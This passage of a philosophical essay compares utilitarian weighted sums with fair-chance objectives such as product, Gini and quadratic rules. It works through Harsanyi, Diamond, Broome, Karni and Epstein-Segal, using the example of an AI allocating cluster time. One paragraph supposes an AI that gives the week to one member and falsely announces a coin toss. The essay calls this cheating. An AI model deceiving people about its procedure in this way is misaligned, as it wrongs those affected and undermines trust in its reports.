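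Piller's answer leaves the cut-off between these cases to judgement. Lazenby avoids a cut-off by letting fairness in chances matter only when the outcomes are equally fair. For a single week, Ana's slightly stronger claim therefore wins outright, as it does under a weighted sum with a tie-breaking rule. Anyone who thinks Ben deserves a chance at 51 to 49 has to reject Lazenby's ordering.

The other accounts have more trouble. If a lottery simply divides the good into shares, it should give Ben a 10% chance when he has 10% of the claim, however unfair it would be for him to win. Under the consent account, Ana could reasonably refuse any lottery that ignored her stronger claim. In *Dividing the indivisible*, Wintein and Heilmann describe a general dilemma: theories that use weighted lotteries either have limited application or face Hooker's objection, while theories that avoid them lead to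 other paradoxes. Wintein and Heilmann turn instead to apportionment, the mathematics of allotting whole seats in a parliament.

Something similar may suit a cluster available every week. Tossing a fair coin each week can still treat members badly over time, since four tosses have a one-in-eight chance of giving the same member all four weeks. According to *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023), the philosopher Gerard Vong criticised Broome's account for this kind of reason, arguing that when a case extends over time, a lottery has to take account of time to be fair. With claims of 51 to 49, a schedule could give Ana 51 weeks out of every 100 and Ben the other 49, but cases where the choice comes up only once are harder.

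### Saving five people or one

Suppose a rescuer can save either five people or one, and all six have equal claims. If each life counts as 1, saving the five scores 5, saving the one scores 1 and tossing a coin between the groups scores 3, so the sum favours saving the five.

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that when a rescuer can save either one person or five others, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure. It gives the one person the same chance as each of the five, as their equal claims require. But he thinks the rescuer should save the five without a toss, because the extra good of doing so outweighs the unfairness to the one person.

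This verdict is a problem for the view that equal chances always come first. The philosopher John Taurek denied any duty to save the larger group, and many of his followers conclude that the rescuer must toss a coin. Henning points out that if Taurek is right and there is also no duty to hold lotteries, the rescuer may simply save the one. Consent doesn't settle the matter, since the five have no reason to agree to a coin toss if the rescuer would otherwise save them.

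Broome can favour the coin in the near-tie case and reject it in the rescue because he weighs fairness against the good lost by tossing. At 0.51 to 0.49, a toss loses about 2% of the best available score, and in the rescue it loses 40%. A designer who wants an AI to follow Broome must therefore decide how large a loss to accept for a fair chance.

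## Replies that keep the weighted sum

On Harsanyi's view, the AI should give up nothing for a fair chance. In 1975 he replied to Diamond that the expected utility axioms apply to a society as strictly as to one person. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called them "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions". He advised anyone who finds the weighted sum too unequal to drop the Pareto condition rather than the axioms. This suits a designer who wants the AI to split the week, but it doesn't answer Diamond's objection, because the axioms alone require the AI to rank the toss and Ana's week equally.

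### Nature's lottery

In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal sums up Harsanyi's simplest argument against lotteries as the point that the allocation after the toss is still 1–0 or 0–1. Diamond's claim was about the chances, so this argument only restates the disagreement.

Harsanyi also argued that tossing a coin would be unnecessary even if randomness did have moral value, because accidents of birth and personal history have already supplied it. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature", as Epstein and Segal quote him. If the AI breaks every tie in alphabetical order, Ana always beats Ben. On Harsanyi's view, because neither of them chose their name, this rule amounts to a fair draw that took place when their parents named them.

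In his best example, genetic engineers could reassign everyone's genes at random, including those for talent. This would give everyone an equal chance of the best genes, but few people think it would be morally better than leaving genes as they are. Epstein and Segal agree but explain the case differently. They argue that a random allocation is the best policy before birth, and that it already happens naturally. After birth, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so a second draw gains nothing. They add, following Sen, that the weighted sum has the odder implication here, because it ranks the reshuffle as exactly as good as leaving genes alone.

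They support the point with an example about organ transplants. Suppose surgeons can transplant organs without risk or cost, and one person's kidney fails. The state can do nothing, or it can pick a citizen at random and force that person to swap kidneys with the patient. A sum with equal weights ranks the two policies equally. A utilitarian would presumably answer that fear of the draw would lower people's utilities, but that answer relies on side effects.

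Military conscription is a harder case for Epstein and Segal. Two people are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue, and one of them must go to war. A lottery seems fairer than a rule that sends the green-eyed one. But nature assigned the eye colours at random, so before birth the rule gave both the same chance. Epstein and Segal reply that randomness is valuable whether a coin or nature provides it. If a society already has the eye-colour rule and sticks to its earlier plans, it will no longer be indifferent about whom to send, and it can keep the rule. If it is still indifferent, it should hold a lottery.

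Their model doesn't determine which of these descriptions is right, because it leaves open the date from which we count people's chances. In the cluster case, alphabetical order looks like a lottery if the committee adopted it before anyone knew who would join, but like favouritism if the designer wrote it when Ana and Ben were already members. Even as a lottery, it is a single draw that decides every tie, so Ben loses all 52 weeks of the year, whereas a weekly coin toss would almost certainly give him some of them.

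Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, trace the dispute to Harsanyi's assumption that an accident of birth and a real chance in life are interchangeable. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being Ana or Ben. If the AI gives Ana the week outright, the observer has a 50% chance of getting it, and gets it only by turning out to be Ana. If the AI tosses a coin, the observer's chance is still 50%, but Ana and Ben now each have a real chance too.

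Grant and colleagues keep most of Harsanyi's framework. The observer accepts each person's preferences about the lotteries that person faces, each person satisfies independence for those lotteries, and the observer satisfies independence for lotteries over identities. These assumptions yield a weighted sum of expected utilities only if the observer is also indifferent between accidents of birth and real chances. An observer who prefers real chances can favour the coin toss. Harsanyi's natural lottery therefore can't independently support the sum, because the argument relies on accepting that lottery as a substitute for the coin toss, which Diamond's supporters refuse to do.

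The assumption has its own drawback. Suppose Ana is comfortable with gambles and Ben finds them hard to bear, though the observer thinks winning is equally good for both and losing equally bad. If accidents of birth and real chances are interchangeable, facing the toss as Ana is exactly as good as facing it as Ben, because both are as good as an even chance of being the member who has the week. But an observer who takes on each person's attitude to risk might well prefer to face it as Ana.

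### Lotteries as useful tools

A defender of the weighted sum can accept lotteries without valuing chances in themselves, because lotteries often have good effects. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots. He reasoned that lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing, but also that nothing else could guard against "partiality and oppression". A utilitarian can fully accept the second reason, because it concerns corrupt or prejudiced choosers.

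Lotteries can also prevent resentment. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, points out that a fair draft may improve recruits' morale, and with it the army's performance. Similarly, suppose that if the AI gives Ana the week on the cluster, Ben stops reporting faults, and the extra failures lower each member's utility by 0.05. Ana's week is then worth 0.95 to her and −0.05 to Ben, for a total of 0.9, while the toss still totals 1. Even at weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the toss scores 0.5 and Ana's week scores 0.46, so the AI chooses the toss. A tie-breaking rule would choose the toss only when the two options scored equally.

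But these benefits don't always require a real lottery. The AI could give Ana the week and falsely announce that it had tossed a coin. If the choice comes up only once and Ben never finds out, he keeps reporting faults and the total is 1, the same as for a real toss. Most people would still think that the AI had cheated him. A utilitarian can reply that lies tend to be discovered. That is a good reason not to build such a system, but it doesn't explain why Ben seems wronged when the lie stays hidden.

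Bias explains even less of the intuition in favour of a coin toss when the chooser is an AI that anyone can inspect. If the AI's weights are equal and nobody has tampered with the utilities, a coin toss has no favouritism to remove, and Diamond's question is still unanswered.

Segal adds that lotteries are simple, because they spare officials from ranking people by age, family or contribution to society, such as a 60-year-old, a 25-year-old and a five-day-old baby. They also let the person in charge avoid "playing God", as Epstein and Segal put it. Harsanyi replied, in Segal's summary, that nobody is obliged to follow the coin. A designer who makes the AI obey a coin has still decided how the week is allocated. Simplicity alone doesn't favor a lottery either, since alphabetical order is simpler.

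Governments hold lotteries in large part because they guard against corrupt officials and reduce anger among losers, but these benefits explain little of a lottery's appeal in Diamond's example, where the government is impartial and the citizens are identical. A utilitarian might add that our intuitions were formed by real lotteries and mislead us in a case without any of the usual benefits. That may be true, but someone could equally say that we resent unfair procedures because they are unfair.

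### Putting fairness into the outcome

Broome accepts that the toss is better but denies that this conflicts with independence. The two seem to conflict because we describe Ana's week in the same way however she came to get it. Ana getting the week after Ben had his chance in a fair draw is a different outcome from Ana getting it because the AI simply passed Ben over, and the second may be worse.

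Let the unfairness cost the loser 0.1. The utilities are then as follows, with Ana's first:

| | Heads | Tails | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Give Ana the week | 1, −0.1 | 1, −0.1 | 0.9 |

The toss now has the higher total whichever way the coin lands, so state dominance supports it. The toss is also consistent with independence. Independence still implies that an even mixture of "the AI passes Ben over" and "the AI passes Ana over" is worth 0.9, as each outcome is, but that mixture is no longer a fair draw. With a penalty of 0.1 and weights of 0.51 and 0.49, Ana's week scores 0.461 and the toss 0.5. The toss stays ahead until Ana has about 54.5% of the total weight. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much benefit the AI will give up for a fair chance.

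Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply. But they note that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction, and both problems are serious.

#### Does independence still rule anything out?

Suppose a designer wants the AI to give Ana exactly a 73% chance of the week, for no particular reason. Expected utility theory ought to constrain such a preference. But if the description of an outcome can include the chances that produced it, the designer can assign extra utility to any outcome that results from a 73% lottery, and the AI will then maximise expected utility by giving Ana that chance.

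The trick works for any ranking that we can express as a score. Let $W(L)$ be the score of lottery $L$, chosen however we like, and give every outcome of $L$ the utility $W(L)$ when it results from $L$. The expected utility of $L$ is then

$$\sum_k p_k\, W(L) = W(L)$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Independence has stopped ruling anything out. The people who made Allais's choices satisfy it too, once "nothing" and "nothing after turning down a sure $2,400" count as different outcomes.

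The axiom has content only if we restrict which differences between outcomes count. A sensible restriction is to distinguish two outcomes only when their difference gives someone a reason to care. A 73% lottery then gets no bonus. But the designer still has to decide whether a fair chance is a reason to care, which is what Harsanyi and Diamond disagreed about. Harsanyi could accept the redescription and set the penalty at zero. So the reply shows that a preference for fair lotteries needn't be irrational, but it gives people who lack that preference no reason to adopt it.

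#### Lotteries that cannot exist

Harsanyi's proof requires the committee to rank every lottery over the outcomes. Some of these lotteries make no sense once the outcomes are redescribed. One would give "Ana wins the week in an even draw against Ben" for certain, but if Ana was certain to win, there was no even draw. Another would give that outcome a 30% chance and otherwise leave the cluster idle, so Ben would be in an even draw that he had no chance of winning. Karni reports that Broome himself recognised the underlying difficulty, that the unfairness of an outcome may depend on what would have happened if the uncertainty had resolved differently.

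One could keep to lotteries that can exist, but then the members no longer satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Let the penalty grow with the unfairness, so that a loser whose chance was $q$, below one half, suffers a penalty of $0.2\,(0.5 - q)$. If the AI passes Ben over completely, the penalty is 0.1, as before. Now let the AI toss one coin to decide whether to hold a fair draw or give Ana the week outright. Overall, Ana has a 75% chance and Ben has 25%. Ben's expected utility for a 75–25 lottery is

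$$0.25 - 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.2125$$

His utilities for the fair draw (0.5) and for Ana's week (−0.1) average 0.2. Expected utility over plain outcomes would make the two numbers equal.

The proof for Ana and Ben also fails at the step where it takes the split's value from the 40–40–20 lottery. After redescription, that lottery has outcomes such as "Ana wins in a 40–40–20 draw", which appear in no other lottery that can exist, so we can't infer the value of Ana's week outright from their values. A designer can still choose to add up fairness-adjusted utilities, but Harsanyi's theorem no longer shows that this is the only acceptable objective.

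One could still insist that the committee rank the impossible lotteries as a thought experiment. This would preserve the mathematical result, but it is hard to see what would make such a ranking right, since the AI will never face the choice.

### Members who care about the procedure

Karni avoids impossible lotteries by defining the members' preferences over procedures instead of outcomes. "Toss a fair coin for the week" is one procedure and "give Ana the week" is another. The members also rank lotteries over procedures, and the expected utility axioms apply only to these lotteries. Harsanyi's theorem then holds, and the committee objective is a weighted sum of the members' utilities for procedures. The chances *within* a procedure don't have to obey expected utility, because Karni thinks that axioms about coping with risk don't apply to what people find fair.

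In his example, a procedure gives the good to one person with probability $\alpha$ and to the other with probability $1-\alpha$, and the members' utilities are

$$u_A = \sqrt{\alpha}, \qquad u_B = \sqrt{1-\alpha}$$

With equal weights, giving the week to Ana scores 1. The fair toss scores about 0.71 for each member, a total of 1.41, which is the highest possible. If the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, the best procedure gives Ana a 52% chance, so a small difference in weight changes the chances only slightly.

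Karni has to treat a lottery *over* procedures differently from a lottery *within* one. Suppose the designer privately tosses a coin and then programs the AI always to favour the winner. Ana and Ben each start with a 50% chance, as they do in an open toss, but afterwards they live with a rule that favours one of them. By Karni's numbers, the private toss scores 1 and the open one 1.41. He illustrates the difference with a story from the economist Mark Machina about a mother with two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and announce the result, or toss it in front of them. She may prefer the second, although the children's chances are the same.

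Karni formalises this by imagining people who choose among lotteries over procedures, knowing they will later forget which lottery they chose and see only the procedure it selected. He calls this a veil of amnesia. It distinguishes the two kinds of lottery, but it also suggests that the open toss is better because of what people will know about it. If so, a faked toss that convinces everyone might be just as good.

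A member can care about a procedure for reasons other than their own chances. Karni describes three patients with equal claims to one kidney. The first patient has a 40% chance under either of two procedures. The other two have 60% and 0% under the first procedure, and 30% each under the second. The first patient may prefer the second procedure because it treats the others more fairly. In Epstein and Segal's model, where fairness matters only to society, this patient is indifferent.

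#### What if the members don't care?

The obvious weakness of Karni's reply is that it depends on who is on the committee. Ana and Ben, as described at the start, care only about their own jobs and value a 50% chance of the week exactly half as much as the week itself. Their utilities for procedures are then $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, every procedure that uses the whole week scores 1, and the AI has no reason to toss a coin. Diamond presumably thought that even selfish citizens deserve a fair chance.

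The reply can also disadvantage people who care about fairness. Suppose Ana cares about it and Ben does not, and her utility falls by 0.3 if Ben never had a chance. Giving her the week outright now yields a total of 0.7, while giving it to Ben outright yields 1, as does the toss. The AI will no longer give the week to Ana outright, but it may give it to Ben outright.

In *Social preferences and expected utility*, Ismail and Peeters (2023) define social utility as the difference between a person's overall utility and their selfish utility. They prove that if overall and selfish utility both follow expected utility, social utility must also be a probability-weighted average over outcomes, so it can't include a preference for equal expected payoffs.

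Suppose unequal chances lower Ana's overall utility by 0.1, whoever benefits, because she dislikes them. Getting the week outright is then worth 0.9 to her overall, and Ben getting it outright is worth −0.1, which average to 0.4. But the toss is worth 0.5 to her selfishly and involves no unfairness, so its overall value is 0.5. One of her two utilities, selfish or overall, must therefore violate expected utility. Her overall preferences could still satisfy it if she selfishly valued the toss at only 0.4, so that a dislike of gambling exactly cancelled her taste for fairness. It would be a strange coincidence if everyone on a committee were like that. Karni avoids the result by not requiring expected utility within procedures, so his members don't satisfy Harsanyi's first premise as Harsanyi intended it.

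### Which theory of risk supports the toss?

Bradley and Stefánsson give up expected utility for the members as well and ask which alternative to it would justify a fair lottery. They assume ex ante Pareto and reduce the question to comparing two amounts.

Suppose the AI must give $100 to Ana or Ben, and can either choose one of them outright or toss a fair coin. The *certainty equivalent* of the toss is the sure sum that a member finds as good as an even chance of $100. The *equality equivalent* of giving one of them $100 outright is the amount that the committee objective would rank as equally good if both members had it. Suppose the certainty equivalent is $40 for both members and the equality equivalent is $30. The toss is as good for each member as having $40, so it is better for both than having $30 each, and the objective therefore ranks it above giving the $100 outright. If the equality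 equivalent were $45, the objective would rank the toss lower. In general, when the members have the same attitude to risk, the toss is better if and only if the objective is more averse to inequality than the members are to risk.

#### Rank-dependent utility

*Rank-dependent utility* is the best-known alternative to expected utility, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defends it as a theory of rational choice. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. A chance $p$ of getting an all-or-nothing good worth 1 is therefore worth $r(p)$. For cautious people, $r$ bends upwards. If $r(p) = p^2$, for example, a 50% chance of the good is worth only 0.25 to them.

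This makes the toss score badly, because it gives Ana and Ben 0.25 each, a total of 0.5, while giving the week to either of them outright is worth 1. An AI that adds up the members' prospects would refuse to toss the coin because of the risk that tossing imposes on both of them.

An objective that penalizes inequality can offset the members' caution, but only if the penalty is large enough. If the AI adds the square roots of the members' prospects, the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 and Ana's week scores 1, so they tie. The toss loses if the members are slightly more cautious, and wins if the objective is slightly more egalitarian. Bradley and Stefánsson find no independent reason to assume that the objective is always more averse to inequality than the members are to risk, and they consider the assumption ad hoc.

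They also appeal to Buchak's argument for egalitarianism, which says that someone choosing for others from behind a veil of ignorance should adopt the most risk-averse attitude within reason. If the AI doesn't know how cautious the committee's members are, it would use this same attitude both to value their chances and to compare their shares, so the preference for the toss would disappear.

Some psychologists and economists fit people's actual choices with a different function, which exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. An AI that added up prospects with this function might hold a lottery among three patients who need the same kidney but give something up to avoid holding one between two, which is hard to defend as a view about fairness. Using rank-dependent utility for the committee's own ranking doesn't work, because it implies state dominance and therefore a tie between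 the toss and Ana's week.

#### Chance-sensitive utility

Bradley and Stefánsson favour their own theory, *chance-sensitive utility*, which lets people value chances as goods in themselves. The value of an outcome can depend on the lottery that produced it. Chances can also have diminishing marginal value, as money does, so going from no chance to a 50% chance is worth more than going from 50% to certainty.

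Suppose a 50% chance of the week is worth 0.6 to each member. The toss is then worth 1.2 in total, while giving Ana the week is worth 1. The toss also distributes value more equally. A utilitarian AI prefers the toss for its higher total, and an egalitarian AI prefers it for both the total and the equality. Bradley and Stefánsson call this support robust because it requires only that the objective not favour inequality for its own sake, and doesn't depend on the exact rate at which the value of chances diminishes.

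Independent evidence supports the assumption that chances have diminishing value. Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, a pattern that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. For example, someone might win a prize by drawing a red ball from either of two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red. The second is equally likely to contain only red balls or none. The first urn gives a known 50% chance, worth 0.6. The second gives a chance of either 100% or 0%, worth 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Someone who values chances this way will choose the first urn.

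Henning's envelope, which already contains the winner's name, is like the second urn. By the numbers above, Ben should choose the coin unless the envelope is more than 60% likely to contain his name, which is the kind of trade Henning thought unreasonable. Ellsberg's pattern suggests that many people would make choices like this, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Someone who agrees with Henning that the chance counts twice will see the pattern as a common mistake.

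Bradley and Stefánsson anticipate members who place no value on chances. They reply that a chance can be good for a person who doesn't want it, just as other things can. Unlike Karni's reply, this covers the selfish Ana and Ben. But an AI that follows it will sometimes put a theory of what is good for its members ahead of what they want. Suppose the committee's weights are 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. The AI scores the toss at 0.6, the same as Ana's week, even though Ana and Ben each value a 50% chance at only 0.5.

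The theory also makes utilities harder to measure. Ana's 0.4 for the split came from her indifference between it and a 40% chance of the week, which assumes that such a chance is worth 0.4. If chances have a value of their own, the designer can no longer read her utilities directly from her choices between lotteries, and needs another way to separate how much she values half a week from how much she values a chance.

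Under this theory, a *fair* coin isn't always best either. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that if the value of chances diminishes faster for one person than for another, an unequal lottery may produce the greatest total. They suggest that the more venturesome person may get the larger chance, but the less venturesome person can get it instead. Suppose a chance $p$ is worth $\sqrt{p}$ to Ana and $p$ to Ben. The total is then highest, at 1.25, when Ana has a 25% chance and Ben has 75%, because Ana gets so much of the value from her first few percent. Bradley and Stefánsson recommend equal chances as a default, partly because a planner seldom knows how people value chances, and partly because a planner who rewarded boldness would encourage people to become less cautious. Committee members could also pretend to value chances differently than they do.

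## Objectives that value equal chances

The replies that keep the weighted sum change what the AI adds up. A designer can instead leave Ana's and Ben's utilities alone and change how the AI combines them. The AI works out each member's expected utility from a lottery and then scores the lottery as

$$W\big(E[u_A],\, E[u_B]\big)$$

where $W$ goes up whenever either number goes up, and prefers two equal numbers to two unequal ones with the same total. This is a *fair-chance objective*. Multiplication is the simplest example: the coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and giving Ana the week scores 1 × 0 = 0.

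Such an objective keeps two of Harsanyi's three premises. The members still rank lotteries by expected utility. Pareto indifference holds because the score depends only on the members' expected utilities, and strong Pareto holds if $W$ rises with each of them. The objective gives up independence for the committee, as Diamond did.

Harsanyi thought a committee had even less reason than an individual to relax the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes his claim that acting for other people demands "higher standards of rationality" than acting for ourselves, and Sen's reply that he didn't believe a higher standard meant independence. Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, agree with Sen. They argue that axioms for a society should come from social norms such as fairness, not from a theory of individual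 choice. Unlike a lone gambler, a committee has the division of chances between people to consider.

### Three functions and the comparisons they need

Economists call the product of utilities the Nash social welfare function, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits its definition to Kaneko and Nakamura (1979). Like Nash's bargaining rule, the product doesn't require the two members' utilities to be measured in a common unit.

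The designer does need to choose a zero for each member's utility, because moving the zeros can change the ranking. On the original scales, the split (0.16) beats Ana's week (0). If we add 1 to everyone's utilities, so that getting nothing is worth 1 and getting the week is worth 2, the coin toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, Ana's week scores 2 and the split scores 1.96, so Ana's week now beats the split. The original zeros also violate strong Pareto, because Ana's week and an idle cluster both score 0, even though Ana's week is better for her and worse for no one. The product satisfies strong Pareto only if every member's utility is always above zero.

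A *generalised Gini* objective sorts the members' expected utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the toss scores 0.5, the split 0.4 and Ana's week 0.33. The AI has to know which member is worse off, so the members' utilities must be measured in a common unit from a common starting point. Where that starting point lies doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility adds that amount to every score.

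A *quadratic* objective uses squares and products of pairs of expected utilities. A symmetric version for two members is

$$W_\theta = \theta\,(u_A^2 + u_B^2) + 2\,u_A u_B$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ now stand for expected utilities and $\theta$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. According to Epstein and Segal, whose theorem supports this form, it makes sense if we can say things like "Ana is twice as well off as Ben". That requires a common unit and a meaningful zero.

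| Objective | Changes to the utility scales that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|
| Sum | Multiply both members' utilities by the same number; add anything to either |
| Product | Multiply each member's utilities by a different number; add nothing |
| Generalised Gini | Multiply both by the same number; add the same amount to both |
| Quadratic | Multiply both by the same number; add nothing |

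A designer who replaces the sum of utilities with the quadratic objective has to decide what level of utility counts as zero, which the sum does not require.

### Epstein and Segal's theorem

Any number of functions favour equal chances, and a designer might reasonably want an argument for one of them. Epstein and Segal looked for axioms that would do for fair chances what Harsanyi's did for the sum. They keep expected utility for the members, strong Pareto and continuity, and replace the committee's independence axiom with two conditions on lotteries $L$ and $M$ that the committee ranks equally:

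- *Mixture symmetry.* A lottery that gives $L$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise $M$ is exactly as good as one that gives $M$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise $L$.
- *Randomisation preference.* If one member prefers $L$ and another prefers $M$, an even chance of each is strictly better than either.

Under mixture symmetry, if the committee ranks Ana's week and Ben's week equally, a biased coin that gives Ana a two-thirds chance must be as good as one that gives Ben a two-thirds chance. Segal's justification is that it doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which option. An AI that preferred the lottery tilted towards Ana would show a bias that contradicts its equal ranking of the two options. Independence implies mixture symmetry, because under independence both biased lotteries tie with $L$.

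Randomisation preference is Diamond's intuition turned into an axiom. It says nothing about options that leave everyone indifferent, since no claims compete there.

Epstein and Segal prove that the committee's ranking satisfies all these conditions if and only if it can be represented by a strictly increasing, *strictly quasi-concave* quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. Strict quasi-concavity means that a point halfway between two equally good combinations of expected utilities is better than both. As with Harsanyi's weights, the axioms do not determine the function's coefficients.

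#### Why the function has to be quadratic

A quadratic function meets the conditions. As the AI shifts probability from $M$ to $L$, the members' expected utilities move along a straight line, and the function's value along that line traces a parabola (or, as a special case, a straight line). If $L$ and $M$ tie, the parabola has the same height at both ends, so it is symmetric about the midpoint, as mixture symmetry requires. Strict quasi-concavity makes the parabola open downward, so its highest point is at the midpoint, which represents a fair coin flip between $L$ and $M$.

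The other direction starts, as Harsanyi's proof does, from the fact that the ranking depends only on the members' expected utilities. The rest of the proof comes from Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), who developed mixture symmetry in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* to describe how individuals choose between gambles. They showed that a ranking with mixture symmetry can take only two forms. On one part of its range, mixing tied lotteries makes no difference, as in expected utility theory. Everywhere else, the ranking is quadratic in the probabilities. Randomisation preference rules out the first form whenever members disagree, so the ranking must be quadratic.

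Higher powers fail mixture symmetry because the score can be asymmetric between two equally good options. Suppose the rescuer who can save five people or one scores each option by multiplying all six people's chances of survival. Saving the five outright and saving the one outright both score 0, because each leaves someone with no chance. Since these tie, mixture symmetry requires a lottery that saves the five with probability 5/6 and the one otherwise to be as good as a lottery that saves the five with probability 1/6 and the one otherwise. But the product is about 0.067 for the first lottery and about 0.0001 for the second. With two members, the product is quadratic and fits the theorem if utilities are above zero, but with three or more it doesn't.

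#### Doubts about the axioms

Mixture symmetry can't be extended to three tied lotteries so that swapping the probabilities of the first two never matters. Suppose the third lottery is the same as the second. Swapping the probabilities then changes the overall chance of the first lottery, but under the extended axiom this change makes no difference. Every mixture of the two lotteries therefore ties, and a fair coin between them is no better than either one. Epstein and Segal reply that the third lottery upsets the symmetry between the other two. That seems right when the third lottery repeats the second. It is less obvious for three patients with equal claims to one kidney, where swapping any two people's chances seems fine, though a symmetric quadratic function allows the swap in that case anyway.

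Randomisation preference looks more doubtful to me than mixture symmetry outside Diamond's example. With $\theta$ at 0.5, giving Ana the week scores 0.5, and so would a split worth about 0.41 to each member. Ana prefers the week and Ben prefers the split, so the axiom requires the AI to prefer a coin toss between the two options to either one. The toss gives Ana an expected utility of about 0.70 and Ben about 0.20, whereas the split treats them alike. The toss is a compromise, but it is hard to call it fairer than the split. Ma and Safra follow Sen in denying that a mixture is always superior, and require only that it is never worse than the less favoured option. The generalised Gini satisfies that weaker condition but not the strict one.

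### A single number for the concern with equality

The symmetric function $W_\theta$ extends to any committee. The AI adds up everyone's squared expected utility, multiplies the total by $\theta$, and adds the product for each pair of members, counted twice. If we set $\theta$ to 1, the result for Ana and Ben is

$$u_A^2 + u_B^2 + 2u_A u_B = (u_A + u_B)^2$$

which gives the same ranking as the plain sum. At 0 it gives the same ranking as the product. In between, the objective moves gradually from one to the other. Epstein and Segal note that this is the most general second-degree polynomial that treats the members symmetrically and doesn't care about a common rescaling, so the single parameter is all the freedom left under those two requirements.

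The function also has a more readable form. For two members, $W_\theta$ ranks lotteries in the same order as

$$\text{mean}^2 - \frac{1-\theta}{1+\theta} \times \text{variance}$$

where the mean and variance are those of the members' expected utilities. At 0.5 the variance counts for a third. Ana's week has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the toss has the same mean and no variance, and the AI prefers the toss for that reason alone. The split has no variance either but a mean of only 0.4. It scores 0.48 in the original formula, against 0.75 for the toss and 0.5 for Ana's week, so this AI would sooner give Ana everything than split. For the split to overtake Ana's week, $\theta$ has to be below about 0.47.

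### The coin or the split

Multiplication can also enter at a different point. The AI could multiply the members' *final* utilities in each outcome and then take the average. This sounds like a technicality, but it reverses the choice:

| Option | Sum of expected utilities | Product of expected utilities | Expected product of final utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the week | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben gets the week | 1 | 0 | 0 |
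| Coin toss | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Split | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

An AI that maximises the product of the members' expected utilities chooses the coin toss. The third AI, which maximises the expected product of their utilities, chooses the split, because someone gets nothing however the coin lands, and the product is then zero. Both members prefer the toss, so the third AI overrules a unanimous committee, as does an AI that maximises the sum of square roots.

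That AI satisfies independence but violates Pareto, whereas fair-chance objectives satisfy Pareto but violate state dominance. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, notes that, by Harsanyi's theorem, anyone who wants a preference for equality must make this kind of choice.

Ex post rules can overrule a preference that all the members share, even when there is no inequality to prevent. Suppose the AI can run both jobs together in an experimental mode, with an even chance that both finish (1, 1) or both crash (0, 0), or in a safe mode worth 0.6 to each member. Both members prefer the safe mode, but a rule that maximizes the expected product of their utilities selects the experimental mode, which scores 0.5 against 0.36. A rule that maximizes the expected sum of the square roots of their utilities can make the opposite mistake. If the safe mode were worth only 0.4 to each,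 that rule would still select it, although both members would prefer the experimental mode.

Fleurbaey's remedy is to average the *equally distributed equivalent*, the utility that would be as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. For the product, this is the square root of $u_A u_B$. The safe mode then scores 0.6 and the experimental mode 0.5, which matches the members' preferences. Fleurbaey proves that, given his dominance conditions, an evaluator who respects unanimous preferences in cases without inequality or without risk must rank options by the expected value of this quantity. The repaired rule still ranks the split (0.4) above the coin toss (0), so it overrules Ana and Ben only when their preferred option would leave one of them worse off than the other.

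The fair-chance AI still leaves one member with nothing. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) makes a similar point about Harsanyi's veil of ignorance, which treats equals equally ex ante but does not rule out extreme inequality ex post. If the committee has asked for the coin toss, I find it hard to see on whose behalf the AI would refuse it. The ex post view has a better case if the loser will need rescuing later, though the members' utilities should arguably reflect that already.

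### What equal chances cost

When the claims are exactly equal, tossing a coin costs nothing in total utility. Now suppose Ben's job is slightly less valuable, so that on a scale comparable with Ana's the whole week is worth 0.8 to him. If Ana gets the week with probability $p$ and Ben gets it otherwise, their expected utilities are $p$ and $0.8(1-p)$. Each objective picks the $p$ that gives the highest score:

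| Objective | Ana's chance | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quadratic, $\theta$ = 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Product | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Generalised Gini (2/3, 1/3) | 44% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The Gini objective gives Ben the larger chance because it equalises expected utilities. The week does him less good, so he needs a larger chance of getting it to reach the same expected utility as Ana. But if the lower expected utility gets less than 1.25 times the weight of the higher one, the AI abruptly switches from equalising to giving Ana the week outright.

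Maximizing the product would give Ana a 50% chance no matter how much the week was worth to Ben, because the result doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility. That property looked like an advantage earlier. If the week were worth 0.01 to Ben, the AI would still toss a fair coin, and the expected total would be about half the attainable total. The loss is greater in larger committees. With ten members who all want the week, maximizing the product gives each a 10% chance, and if nine of them barely care, the committee loses almost 90% of the attainable total.

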